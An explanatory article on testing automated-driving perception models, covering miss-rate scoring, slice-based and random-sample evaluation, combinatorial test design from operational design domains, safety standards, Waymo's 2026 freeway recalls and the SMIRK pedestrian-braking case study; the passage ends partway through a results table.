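# Non-i.i.d. test sets and slice-based evaluation for perception models in automated driving

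## What a test set measures and what an average leaves out

A perception model is a trained model that detects, locates or labels objects in an automated vehicle's sensor data. The data come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns the data into a list of the road users and other movable objects around the car, and a planning module uses the list to decide how to steer and brake. The list can be wrong because, for example, the system underestimates a road user's speed, labels a pedestrian as a cyclist or fails to detect a road user (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*).

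Developers evaluate a perception model on a test set, a collection of recordings that were not used in training and are labeled with the correct answers. The test set usually resembles the training data, and the result is usually a single average over all of it. Some developers instead select recordings for a specific purpose, such as testing the model at night, so the mix of situations no longer matches everyday driving. Others keep their existing test set but report results separately for slices, which are subsets that share a stated property, such as pedestrians at night. Both practices address the same weakness of the single average, which is easiest to see from how the score is calculated.

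### Scoring a pedestrian detector

A pedestrian detector takes a camera image and returns a set of rectangles, or boxes, each marking a place where the model has found a person and each carrying a confidence score between 0 and 1. The reference labels, known as ground truth, are usually boxes that human annotators have drawn around the pedestrians in the same image. A scoring program pairs the predicted boxes with the true ones. Its common yardstick is intersection over union (IoU), the area that a predicted box *b* and a true box *g* share, divided by the area they cover together:

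$$\text{IoU}(b,g) = \frac{\text{area}(b \cap g)}{\text{area}(b \cup g)}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two boxes of equal size must each overlap two thirds of the other to reach 0.5, the usual threshold for a match.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, describe a typical procedure. The program discards every prediction below a chosen confidence threshold and works through the rest from the most confident to the least. If a prediction overlaps a true box with an IoU of at least 0.5, the pair counts as a true positive. Any further prediction on the same pedestrian is a false positive, and so is a prediction that matches nobody. True boxes that remain without a partner at the end are false negatives, or misses. The miss rate is then

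$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{true positives} + \text{misses}}$$

which is the share of real pedestrians that the model fails to detect, and equals one minus recall. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct. There is no count of true negatives, because, as Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, points out, a list of objects represents the absence of objects only implicitly.

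A detector's miss rate depends heavily on the confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. ALFNet missed 7.17% of the pedestrians when every prediction counted and 60.62% when only predictions with a confidence of 0.75 or more did. For Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, the same change raised the miss rate from 1.20% to 10.80%. A miss rate therefore means little without its threshold, and a low threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Average precision avoids the choice of a single threshold by averaging precision over the recall levels produced as the threshold moves through its whole range. Pedestrian research also uses the log-average miss rate, which summarizes the curve of miss rate against false positives per image (*From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection*, 2020).

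The score also depends on the matching rule and the labels. nuScenes, a public driving dataset, matches a detection to a labeled object when their centers lie within 2 meters of each other on the ground, regardless of IoU. Hoss gives the example of a perception system that detects only the rear end of a truck. Under common thresholds, the detected and labeled boxes may fail to match, so the truck counts as both a false positive and a miss, even though the rear end is the part that matters to the car behind it. Annotators also disagree about edge cases. Hoss concludes that nobody can define these counts with full objectivity, and asks testers to publish the rules they used.

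### The i.i.d. test set and the operational design domain

A developer who reports a miss rate of 5% wants to say something about pedestrians outside the test set. The standard justification is statistical. Suppose the developer draws *n* examples independently from one fixed distribution, normally the one that the training data came from. The examples are then independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. For a model *f* that assigns a label to each input *x*, the error on the test set is the share of wrong answers:

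$$\text{test error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label, and the bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This number is close to the error on the whole distribution if the test set is large enough and the model does not depend on it. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of an image benchmark, describes this as arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning. The same reasoning applies to detection, where the examples are real pedestrians and the wrong answers are misses.

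A test set can break the i.i.d. assumption through its mix of situations or through dependence between its samples, and either fault can occur without the other. A set of 1,000 night images from 1,000 separate trips has a mix far from everyday driving, but its images are almost independent of one another. A single long recording of ordinary commuting may have roughly the right mix, but its frames depend heavily on one another. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second yield 300 images, perhaps all of the same pedestrian. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn of a related problem: evaluation becomes unreliable when nearly identical frames from one sequence end up in both the training set and the test set. A selected test set, one whose contents somebody chose for a reason, is non-i.i.d. because of its mix, and its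 samples may or may not be independent.

The right mix of test data for an automated vehicle depends first on its operational design domain (ODD). J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines the ODD as the conditions in which an automated driving function is designed to work, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and characteristics of the traffic and the road. An ODD might be limited to divided highways in daylight, without snow, at speeds up to 130 km/h. The concept is now part of international regulation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the draft required manufacturers to describe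 the ODD by its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users.

An ODD of this kind specifies which conditions can occur but not how often. A function approved for day and night may encounter 5% or 30% of its pedestrians in the dark, depending on where and when people use it. The ODD also leaves most visual detail unspecified. Abrecht and colleagues note that a specification can name traffic lights, lanes and weather, but that the combinations become practically infinite at the level of colors, textures and pixels. The same detector can therefore score quite differently on two test sets that both lie entirely within the ODD.

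### Slices and the weighted sum

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give a precise definition of what a slice-based evaluation measures. Every sample *s* in the test set *D* receives an error value $e_s$, which is 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. In object detection a sample is an object and not an image, so that a photograph of ten pedestrians contributes ten samples. A slice *S* is a subset of *D*, and its error rate is the mean error over its members:

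$$\bar{e}_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} e_s$$

A weak slice is one whose error rate is clearly above the rate for the whole test set. This condition alone is too easy to meet. The set of all missed pedestrians has an error rate of 100%, but a developer learns nothing new from it. The members of a useful slice must share a property that a person can state, such as "pedestrians with more than 90% of the body hidden", because otherwise the developer doesn't know what further data to collect.

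The link between slice errors and the overall error is a short piece of algebra. Divide the test set into slices $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that do not overlap and that together contain every sample, and let $w_k = |S_k|/|D|$ be the share of samples in slice *k*. Grouping the sum over all samples by slice gives

$$\bar{e}_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s \in S_k} e_s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bar{e}_{S_k}$$

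The overall error is exactly the sum of the slice errors, each weighted by its slice's share of the objects, provided that the slices do not overlap and the error is a mean over real objects. "At night" and "partly hidden" overlap, so a developer who wants to add them up must first split the objects into hidden at night, visible at night, hidden by day and visible by day. The miss rate is a mean over real objects, but average precision is not, since it depends on the ranking of all predictions together, including false alarms. A false alarm at night can go into the night slice, but it cannot be sliced by age or pose because there is no person whose age or pose an annotator could record.

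Take a test set in which 95% of the pedestrians appear by day and 5% by night. The current model misses 4% of those in daylight and 40% of those in the dark. A developer trains a new model and compares the two:

| | Share of pedestrians | Current model, miss rate | New model, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 4% | 3% |
| Night | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Overall | 100% | 5.8% | 5.35% |

The overall miss rate is the weighted sum of the day and night rates, which is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8% for the current model and 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 50% = 5.35% for the new one. In a test set of 10,000 pedestrians, the new model detects 95 more by day and 50 fewer at night. Judged by the average, it should replace the current model, even though it misses half of the pedestrians at night.

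This can happen because day has 19 times the weight of night in the average, so an improvement of one percentage point by day offsets a loss of up to 19 points by night. With a daytime miss rate of 3%, the night rate could climb to 59% before the overall rate returned to 5.8%. The new model has the lower overall miss rate only if fewer than one pedestrian in eleven appears at night. On a test set that is half night, the current model misses 22% of pedestrians and the new one 26.5%, even though each model's day and night miss rates are unchanged.

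Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, point out that a test that weights every example equally is least sensitive to failures in rare situations, and that a model with 99% accuracy can have severe faults in the remaining 1%. Outside the car industry, *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced a search tool called Slice Finder, had already warned that overall performance can fail to reflect performance on smaller slices. *AutoSlicer* (2022), which describes a tool for machine-learning systems in production, says that a new model should not go into service if it performs poorly on sensitive slices, a rule that would exclude the new pedestrian detector.

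Whether it would be wrong to deploy the new model depends on more than the miss rates. Safety engineers commonly express risk as exposure (how often a situation occurs) times severity (how bad the consequences are). Abrecht and colleagues observe that the distribution of the data captures exposure, while severity has to be added separately, for instance through extra weights. If a missed pedestrian were equally dangerous by day and by night, 45 fewer misses per 10,000 would be a real gain. If a miss at night were twice as dangerous, the new model would be slightly worse overall, because the 50 additional night misses would count as 100 against the 95 that it avoids by day. The developer still has to make this judgment, but needs the results for each slice to do so, and these cannot be recovered from the single average.

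### Slicing an old test set or assembling a new one

Slicing an existing test set takes little work. The images, labels and model predictions already exist, so the developer only has to sort the pedestrians by metadata, meaning descriptive attributes such as lighting, distance or occlusion. The overall score doesn't change. However, sorting adds no data, so if the collection contains hardly any pedestrians at night, the night slice will be tiny. Assembling a new test set removes that limit, because the developer can record at night or pick night scenes from a much larger archive. But the developer then chooses the shares $w_k$, so the overall score no longer estimates the error in everyday driving.

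An experiment by Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, shows both effects on real data. Hüger, who works at the automotive software company CARIAD, took 1,000 front-camera images from a public driving dataset and defined slices within them, among them night, small or distant pedestrians, and pedestrians close to vehicles. From the same 1,000 images Hüger then put together two test sets of 200, one at random and one from the images with the highest risk scores, and ran the same unchanged detector on both. It missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random set and 87.3% in the high-risk set. (Both rates are very high; the detector was the smallest version of a general-purpose model, working on images of reduced size.)

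The detector scored eight percentage points higher on the high-risk set, which was supposed to be harder. Hüger warns against reading this as robustness, because the high-risk set contained more pedestrians and more images in which the detector had reported at least one person. The selection method contributed to this. Several of the risk tags, such as the one for small pedestrians, came from the detector's own output, so an image in which it detected nobody could not receive them. The same detector was used on both sets, and the gap reflects how the sets were put together.

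Night driving shows the other limit. Only two of the 1,000 images (0.2%) counted as night. Both were in the high-risk set, where they made up 1% of the images, and the random set had none. Two images are far too few to support a miss rate, so Hüger left night out of the results by slice. Sorting the same images further would not have helped. There are four main views on where more test data should come from: a random sample of driving, a written description of the operating conditions, interactions between vehicles and pedestrians, and the model's own errors.

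## The case for testing on a random sample of driving

A developer who needs more test data can pick drives at random from a list of those that cars make in service, then score the perception model on the recordings. Conditions such as night, rain and crowded crossings each appear in the test about as often as they do on the road, because nobody selects for them. The result estimates the error rate that users will encounter, and a short formula gives its margin of error.

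### An estimate with the right weights

Let *p* be the probability that the model misses the pedestrian in a pedestrian interaction, a stretch of driving in which a pedestrian and a vehicle may have to respond to each other. If the developer draws *n* interactions at random, the share of misses among them is an unbiased estimate of *p*: over many repetitions of the test, the results would average out at *p* itself. The weighted sum behind the day and night example explains why. Across all driving in service,

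$$p = \sum_{k} W_k\, e_k$$

where $W_k$ is the share of interactions that belong to situation *k* and $e_k$ is the miss rate in that situation. A random draw lands in situation *k* with probability $W_k$, so the sample has the right weights on average. The developer does not need to know any of these shares, or even to have thought of the situation. A pedestrian who carries a mattress across a wet road in low sun counts for as much as such pedestrians count in real traffic. A tester who starts from a selected test set can reweight the results afterwards, but only for conditions whose real shares are known.

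Chance also supplies the margin of error. For a large sample with at least a few misses, the 95% margin is approximately

$$\pm\, 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed miss rate. With 50 misses in 1,000 interactions, the estimate is 5% and the margin 1.35 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many interactions. The size of the fleet hardly matters: 1,000 random interactions are as informative about a million cars as about a hundred.

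### Why the unit should not be a frame

The formula holds only for independent draws, which the frames of one video are not. Even separate recordings can be correlated, because developers often return to the same locations, as Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out. A standard result from survey statistics shows how much the dependence between frames matters. If each of *n* interactions contributes *m* frames, and the errors on two frames of the same interaction have a correlation of ρ, the frames are worth only

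$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 100 interactions of ten seconds each, filmed at 30 frames per second. They yield 30,000 frames, but with a correlation of 0.5 these carry as much information as 199 independent frames. A developer who put 30,000 into the formula for the margin would report a margin about twelve times too narrow.

Counting frames also gives more weight to longer encounters. A pedestrian who waits at a crossing for 20 seconds contributes 600 frames, while one who steps out between parked cars a second before the car arrives contributes 30. The average then depends mostly on people who stand still in plain view. A single missed frame is also not necessarily a failure. Willers and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch note that tracking software can bridge a gap of one frame, whereas a miss over several consecutive frames is much more serious.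 The tester therefore has to define failure for a whole interaction, for instance as half a second without a detection while the pedestrian is near the car's path.

Even interactions are not fully independent if they come from the same drive, because they share the weather, the streets and any dirt on the lens. A developer who uses every interaction from 100 drives should treat the drive as the unit when computing the margin of error. Alternatively, the developer can pool the interactions from all drives and sample at random from the pool. Picking one interaction from each drive would over-represent drives with few interactions.

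### The bound for zero failures

A good model may get through the whole test without a miss. The estimate is then zero and so is the margin from the formula above, although nobody would conclude that the model never fails. The tester needs an upper limit instead. If the miss probability is *p* and the interactions are independent, the probability of no miss in *n* interactions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value $p_U$ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

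$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true miss probability were higher than $p_U$, the chance of a run with no misses would be less than 5%. The 95% confidence level applies to the method, not to the particular model. A tester who always computes the limit this way will set it too low in at most 5% of tests.

A tester thus needs about 30,000 interactions without a miss to show that the miss probability is below 1 in 10,000. The requirement rises to about 47,000 interactions with one miss and about 63,000 with two. The model's true miss probability must also be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true miss probability of 1 in 30,000, a third of the target, completes 30,000 interactions without a miss only 37% of the time.

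A random sample must be much larger to support a claim about one condition than a claim about driving as a whole. If one interaction in a thousand involves a pedestrian in heavy fog, for example, the sample needs about 30 million interactions to include 30,000 such interactions.

| Interactions without a miss | 95% upper limit, all driving | Expected number in fog | 95% upper limit, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
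| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 1% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 30,000 | 0.01% |

In the second row, the developer has shown that the model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians overall, but it could still miss almost 1 in 10 in fog.

### Problems that nobody foresaw

The argument for random sampling is strongest for dangers that nobody has listed. A tester who already knows that fog is dangerous can find it with less effort than by waiting for it to appear in a random sample. Willers and colleagues recommend targeted tests for known or predictable critical cases, but argue that the unknown and unpredictable problems of a neural network in open traffic "can only be identified *by chance*". They conclude that developers must collect field test data randomly, within a documented plan for covering the ODD.

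Their reason is that a neural network responds to patterns of pixel values, while people describe a difficult scene by its contents, such as low light, an unusual pose or a half-hidden body. A scene that looks trivial to a person may therefore be hard for the network, so a tester cannot reliably tell in advance which rare situations will be critical. Abrecht and colleagues add that real recordings, unlike test tracks and synthetic images, contain random low-level details that nobody specified.

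Expert lists have a similar gap. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues examine testing on a manageable set of described traffic situations. Experts can reduce the number of relevant phenomena they miss, but they cannot guarantee that a list is complete or work through all the combinations. This kind of testing also often assumes that a slight change in a situation changes the result only slightly, so that success in one scene carries over to similar ones. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that this holds for perception, because minor changes in the input can make a learned classifier fail. Testing on a random sample doesn't need this assumption, because it estimates the share of failures without generalizing from any one scene to similar ones.

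A random sample can measure the effect of situations that no tester has thought of. If there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, each occurring in one interaction in a million, together they make up one interaction in a thousand. A random sample of 30,000 interactions will contain about 30 of them, nearly all of different kinds. The other 970 or so kinds remain unknown to the developer, but the 30 are a fair sample of the whole group, so the estimated error rate includes, on average, whatever the group adds to it. A list of foreseen dangers gives no information about how much these situations add to the error rate.

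Developers may also tune a model to the test. Willers and colleagues observe that developers tend to keep training until the model meets its goals on the test data, and that repeated use of one test set leads them to overestimate performance. They want the set for the final evaluation to stay unseen until then. A published set of chosen situations is easy to tune to, because engineers can work through it item by item. A random set also loses its value once developers have used it to make decisions, but they can replace it with a new draw from ordinary driving without having to think of new dangers, and they can compare the new result directly with the old one.

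### Cost, rare conditions and change

Willers and colleagues write that capturing rare critical scenarios by chance would take a practically impossible number of driving hours, and that field tests have to be combined with other methods. Neurohr and colleagues likewise consider test programs based on distance driven infeasible for SAE Level 3 and above, where the driver no longer has to watch the road.

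For perception alone, labeling is a bigger obstacle than driving. If a car in a city has 50 pedestrian interactions per hour, 30 million interactions take 600,000 hours, which 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would complete in two months. Someone must also check whether each pedestrian was really there and whether the model missed them. At one minute per interaction, that is 500,000 hours of work, or nearly 280 working years. A second model could produce the labels, but if it made one mistake per thousand interactions, its mistakes would outnumber the failures the test is meant to find by ten to one. The same recordings can be used to test several versions of a model, though tuning limits this reuse.

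Most of that effort would go into easy cases. In the fog example, 999 of every 1,000 labeled interactions are irrelevant to the claim about fog. Abrecht and colleagues note that independent sampling from one fixed distribution is not always suitable for measuring how a specific factor affects a model. Random sampling also covers situations in proportion to their exposure, regardless of severity.

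Another objection is that a random sample can represent only the drives it is drawn from. Before a service opens there are no customers' drives to sample, so the developer has to send out test cars, and somebody chooses the cities, routes and months. Neurohr and colleagues say that experts must justify the chosen locations as representative of the intended ODD. The sample therefore still depends on the tester's judgment about where to record. A developer can reduce the problem by fixing the number of drives per city and month in proportion to expected use and drawing at random within each group, but a city that is not in the plan has no chance of selection.

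The conditions also change after the test. A sample from June contains no snow, but recording for a full year solves that problem. Lasting changes are harder to handle. Willers and colleagues mention new vehicle models with a different appearance, and Neurohr and colleagues mention new traffic rules and human drivers who adapt to automated cars. The 3/*n* bound applies only to the version of the model that was tested and the traffic that was sampled. Both groups call for monitoring and updates throughout a vehicle's life.

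### Waymo's mileage record and the closed freeway lanes

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes large-scale evidence from ordinary driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Seven of the crashes injured pedestrians, whereas Waymo would have expected 93 at the human rate. These figures cover all of the driverless miles in those areas rather than a sample, and customer demand largely determines the mix of trips. They reflect the whole vehicle's performance, including planning and braking, and not the perception model alone.

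The bound for zero failures also applies to rare events per mile, and it falls as mileage grows. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because its cars had none in either city. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles put the upper limit at 0.045 such crashes per million miles, below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles put it at 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone does not establish an improvement.

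The average also depends on where the cars drive. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, so a different mix of miles would change the overall figure. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million earlier miles and counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police. It found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate across four markets but higher in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo acknowledges further limits: its cities have no appreciable snow, its mileage is still too small for a separate result on fatal crashes, and the comparison covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven few freeway miles.

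The trouble arose on freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began to resume freeway trips on June 25. The new software did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9.

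According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. The department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and at the end of November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

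These events are consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways and would not be changed by incidents without injuries in any case. They also show why incident reports cannot replace random sampling. The filing lists 13 entries into construction zones in spring, and Rivers counts 11 incidents in autumn, but neither gives the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. Without that number, nobody can say whether the June update lowered the failure rate. By the 3/*n* bound, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures in a row without an entry to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

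The case gives mixed support to the argument from unforeseen problems. The filing attributes the entries to the system either failing to recognize construction zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A tester might well not have guessed that cars would pass between cones for the second reason, and real driving revealed it. Driving in service also exposed a problem with standing water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that an empty Waymo car came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20. But closed lanes and flooded roads are familiar hazards, and a tester could have listed both before the first car went into service.

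## Test sets written from a description of operating conditions

Testers can list the conditions in which a car must work, such as closed lanes and flooded roads, decide which combinations to test, and then record or simulate matching scenes instead of waiting for a car to encounter them. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) describe such a method from Bosch in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They assume that the test set of a safety-critical function must contain every known, relevant effect, and they are interested in each individual test rather than in an average. A relevant condition therefore belongs in the test set even if it rarely occurs.

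### From an ODD to a list of tests

The tester begins by dividing the ODD into dimensions, such as the time of day, and listing the possible values of each. Gladisch and colleagues do this for a scene in which a child crosses in front of an approaching car at an intersection with traffic lights. The scene is based on the tests of Euro NCAP, the European program that rates the safety of new cars. Seven dimensions describe the surroundings (time of day, haze, street condition, sky, rain, reflections and shadows on the road), and three describe the road user (type, pose and contrast with the background). Each dimension has between two and five values, which gives 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet and icy streets always reflect light removes 2,304 combinations that make no physical sense, leaving 9,216.

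A larger project needs more than a table because experts on weather, roads and cameras all contribute. Many groups use an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and their relations, which both people and software can read. Herrmann, Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, propose a way to build one for perception that includes features particularly important to neural networks. They used it to create a synthetic test set for a case similar to Euro NCAP's.

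The dimensions then have to become data requirements, which specify what the test set must contain and in what quantity. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, divides the usual requirements into two kinds. Label requirements include a minimum number of different traffic signs and a record of how much of each object is hidden. Environment requirements include the distance driven in each country, by day and by night, in cities and on highways.

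A chosen combination, such as "child, night, wet street, low contrast", is only an abstract test case, and the team still has to obtain images for it. It can search its archive for a matching scene, send out a driver to record one, or simulate it. Abbaspour and colleagues describe planning test drives as an optimization problem of covering as many of the required combinations as possible in as few kilometers as possible. For simulation, *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll et al., 2022) describes how to automatically convert scenarios from an ontology into OpenSCENARIO, a file format that driving simulators can run.

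### Pairwise combinations

Few teams can afford 9,216 test cases for one crossing, and each further dimension multiplies the number. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, reduces it by requiring only that every combination of a few values appears somewhere in the test set. In pairwise testing, every value of each dimension must appear at least once with every value of every other dimension. Three dimensions with two values each have eight full combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

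| Test | Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Adult |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Child |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Child |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Adult |

There are 12 pairs of conditions, such as night with rain or rain with child, and each test contains three pairs. The set does not contain a child at night in the rain, so a model that fails only when all three conditions occur together would pass.

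*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) gives the usual measure of how complete such a set is. For combinations of *t* values,

$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{\text{number of } t\text{-way combinations in the test set}}{\text{number of possible } t\text{-way combinations}}$$

The four tests above have a pairwise coverage of 100% and a three-way coverage of 50%.

For the crossing child, Gladisch and colleagues needed 21 tests to cover all 321 possible pairs. At least 20 tests are needed, because four times of day and five street conditions make 20 pairs, and each test can contain only one of these. Covering all three-way combinations takes 73 tests, and all eight-way combinations 4,393. When test cases were instead drawn at random from the same model, 21 tests missed about 28 pairs on average and 50 missed about three, while 100 usually covered them all. This comparison favors random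 sampling, because every value in the model was equally likely. If 1% of interactions on the road took place on ice and 1% in fog, independently of each other, the two would occur together in about one in 10,000 interactions.

The argument for testing only pairs or triples of conditions comes from experience with ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90% of software failures. It also notes that some faults appear only when more values coincide, and recommends adding random tests. In ordinary software, a fault that depends on two settings usually appears every time they occur together, but a neural network may fail only some of the time. If a detector misses 30% of children in fog, a single image of a child in fog has a 70% chance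 of not revealing the problem, and the tester would need nine independent images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. One test per pair therefore shows that the test set includes the pair, but not that the model handles it.

The share of passed tests is also not an error rate. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports an experiment on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, with test sets that covered all two-, three- or four-way combinations of values in a small ontology. None of these sets reproduced the quality figures that the model's developer had given. The overall error is a weighted sum of slice errors, and the figures differ because a combinatorial set gives rare values about as much weight as common ones.

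Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in existing data. Gladisch and colleagues analyzed Cityscapes, a public set of street images, by treating each of 34 object classes as present in or absent from an image. The 2,307 training images contained 89.8% of the possible pairs of these values, and the 464 validation images contained 82.9%. No validation image showed a tunnel. Some of the other gaps were harmless, such as those caused by part of the recording car being visible in every image. A person still has to decide which missing pairs matter.

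### What AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 ask of test data

A test set of this kind usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS, a guidance document from the University of York, explains how to build one for a machine-learning component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians. Under AMLAS, a team derives its data requirements from the safety requirements and keeps three separate datasets. Developers train the model on development data and check their progress on internal test data. The verification data is for the final test and must not influence training.

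The data should also be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and Borg and colleagues turned each of these properties into checkable requirements. For relevance, every image must show a road within the ODD. For completeness, the data must include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 meters, from all angles, and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. Balance concerns gender and age. For accuracy, each labeled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. A table shows which safety requirement each data requirement supports.

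The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it proposes a life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design through safety analysis and verification to maintenance. Developers look for shortcomings in the data that could make the system unsafe, and link each safety requirement to its dataset requirements in both directions. A tester who finds the night images inadequate can then see which safety requirement depends on them, and if that requirement changes, the team can see which data to check again.

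Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a traffic sign detector. Hawkins calculates an acceptable probability of missing any one stop sign from the acceptable number of misses per 1,000 miles and the number of signs a car is likely to pass. Hawkins then uses frame rate, speed and braking distance to derive the requirement that the detector correctly detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 meters. The developers start with a coarse description of the ODD and add detail as they learn which features affect the detector. If the detector meets a requirement in only some conditions, they must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

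*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. A team can therefore show that its test set matches the requirement without being able to justify the 95% target.

Practice is also less settled than the documents suggest. Abbaspour and colleagues find little published work on how to turn a dataset's safety properties into measurable limits backed by evidence. Suppliers and carmakers also exchange datasets and models, and they may describe the same conditions in different words. *Ontology-supported AI Model and Dataset Management* (2026) addresses this with a shared ontology for dataset and model metadata.

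### SMIRK: 4,928 scenarios and a held-back child

SMIRK is an old system, but it remains useful because its developers, a group of Swedish research institutes and companies, published the software, the data and the whole safety case. They limited the ODD to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the car driving at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects the image if it differs too much from the training data, so that the car does not brake for an object such as a traffic cone.

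The team ran 616 scenarios with each of the simulator's eight human figures, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from one of two sides, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it moves parallel to the road, toward the car or away from it, at one of four speeds and seven lateral positions. The team could run every combination because the tests were simulated and the grid had few dimensions.

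Borg and colleagues then split the data by figure into development, internal test and verification sets. A random split of the images would have put almost identical frames of the same figure into all three. The development set contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the internal test set contained another man and another woman. The team kept a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and the only child for verification by engineers who had not worked on the model.

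On the internal test data the detector had a recall of 0.999, with 191 misses among 135,139 pedestrians. On the verification data, with 202,712 pedestrians, it had 4,255 misses:

| Verification slice | Recall, detector alone | Misses | Recall with anomaly detector | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 0.979 | 4,255 | 0.965 | 7,017 |
| Children (one figure) | 0.939 | 4,126 | 0.936 | 4,329 |
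| Male (one figure) | 0.999 | 54 | 0.962 | 2,600 |
| Female (one figure) | 0.999 | 74 | 0.999 | 87 |
| Occluded | 0.840 | 165 | 0.781 | 226 |

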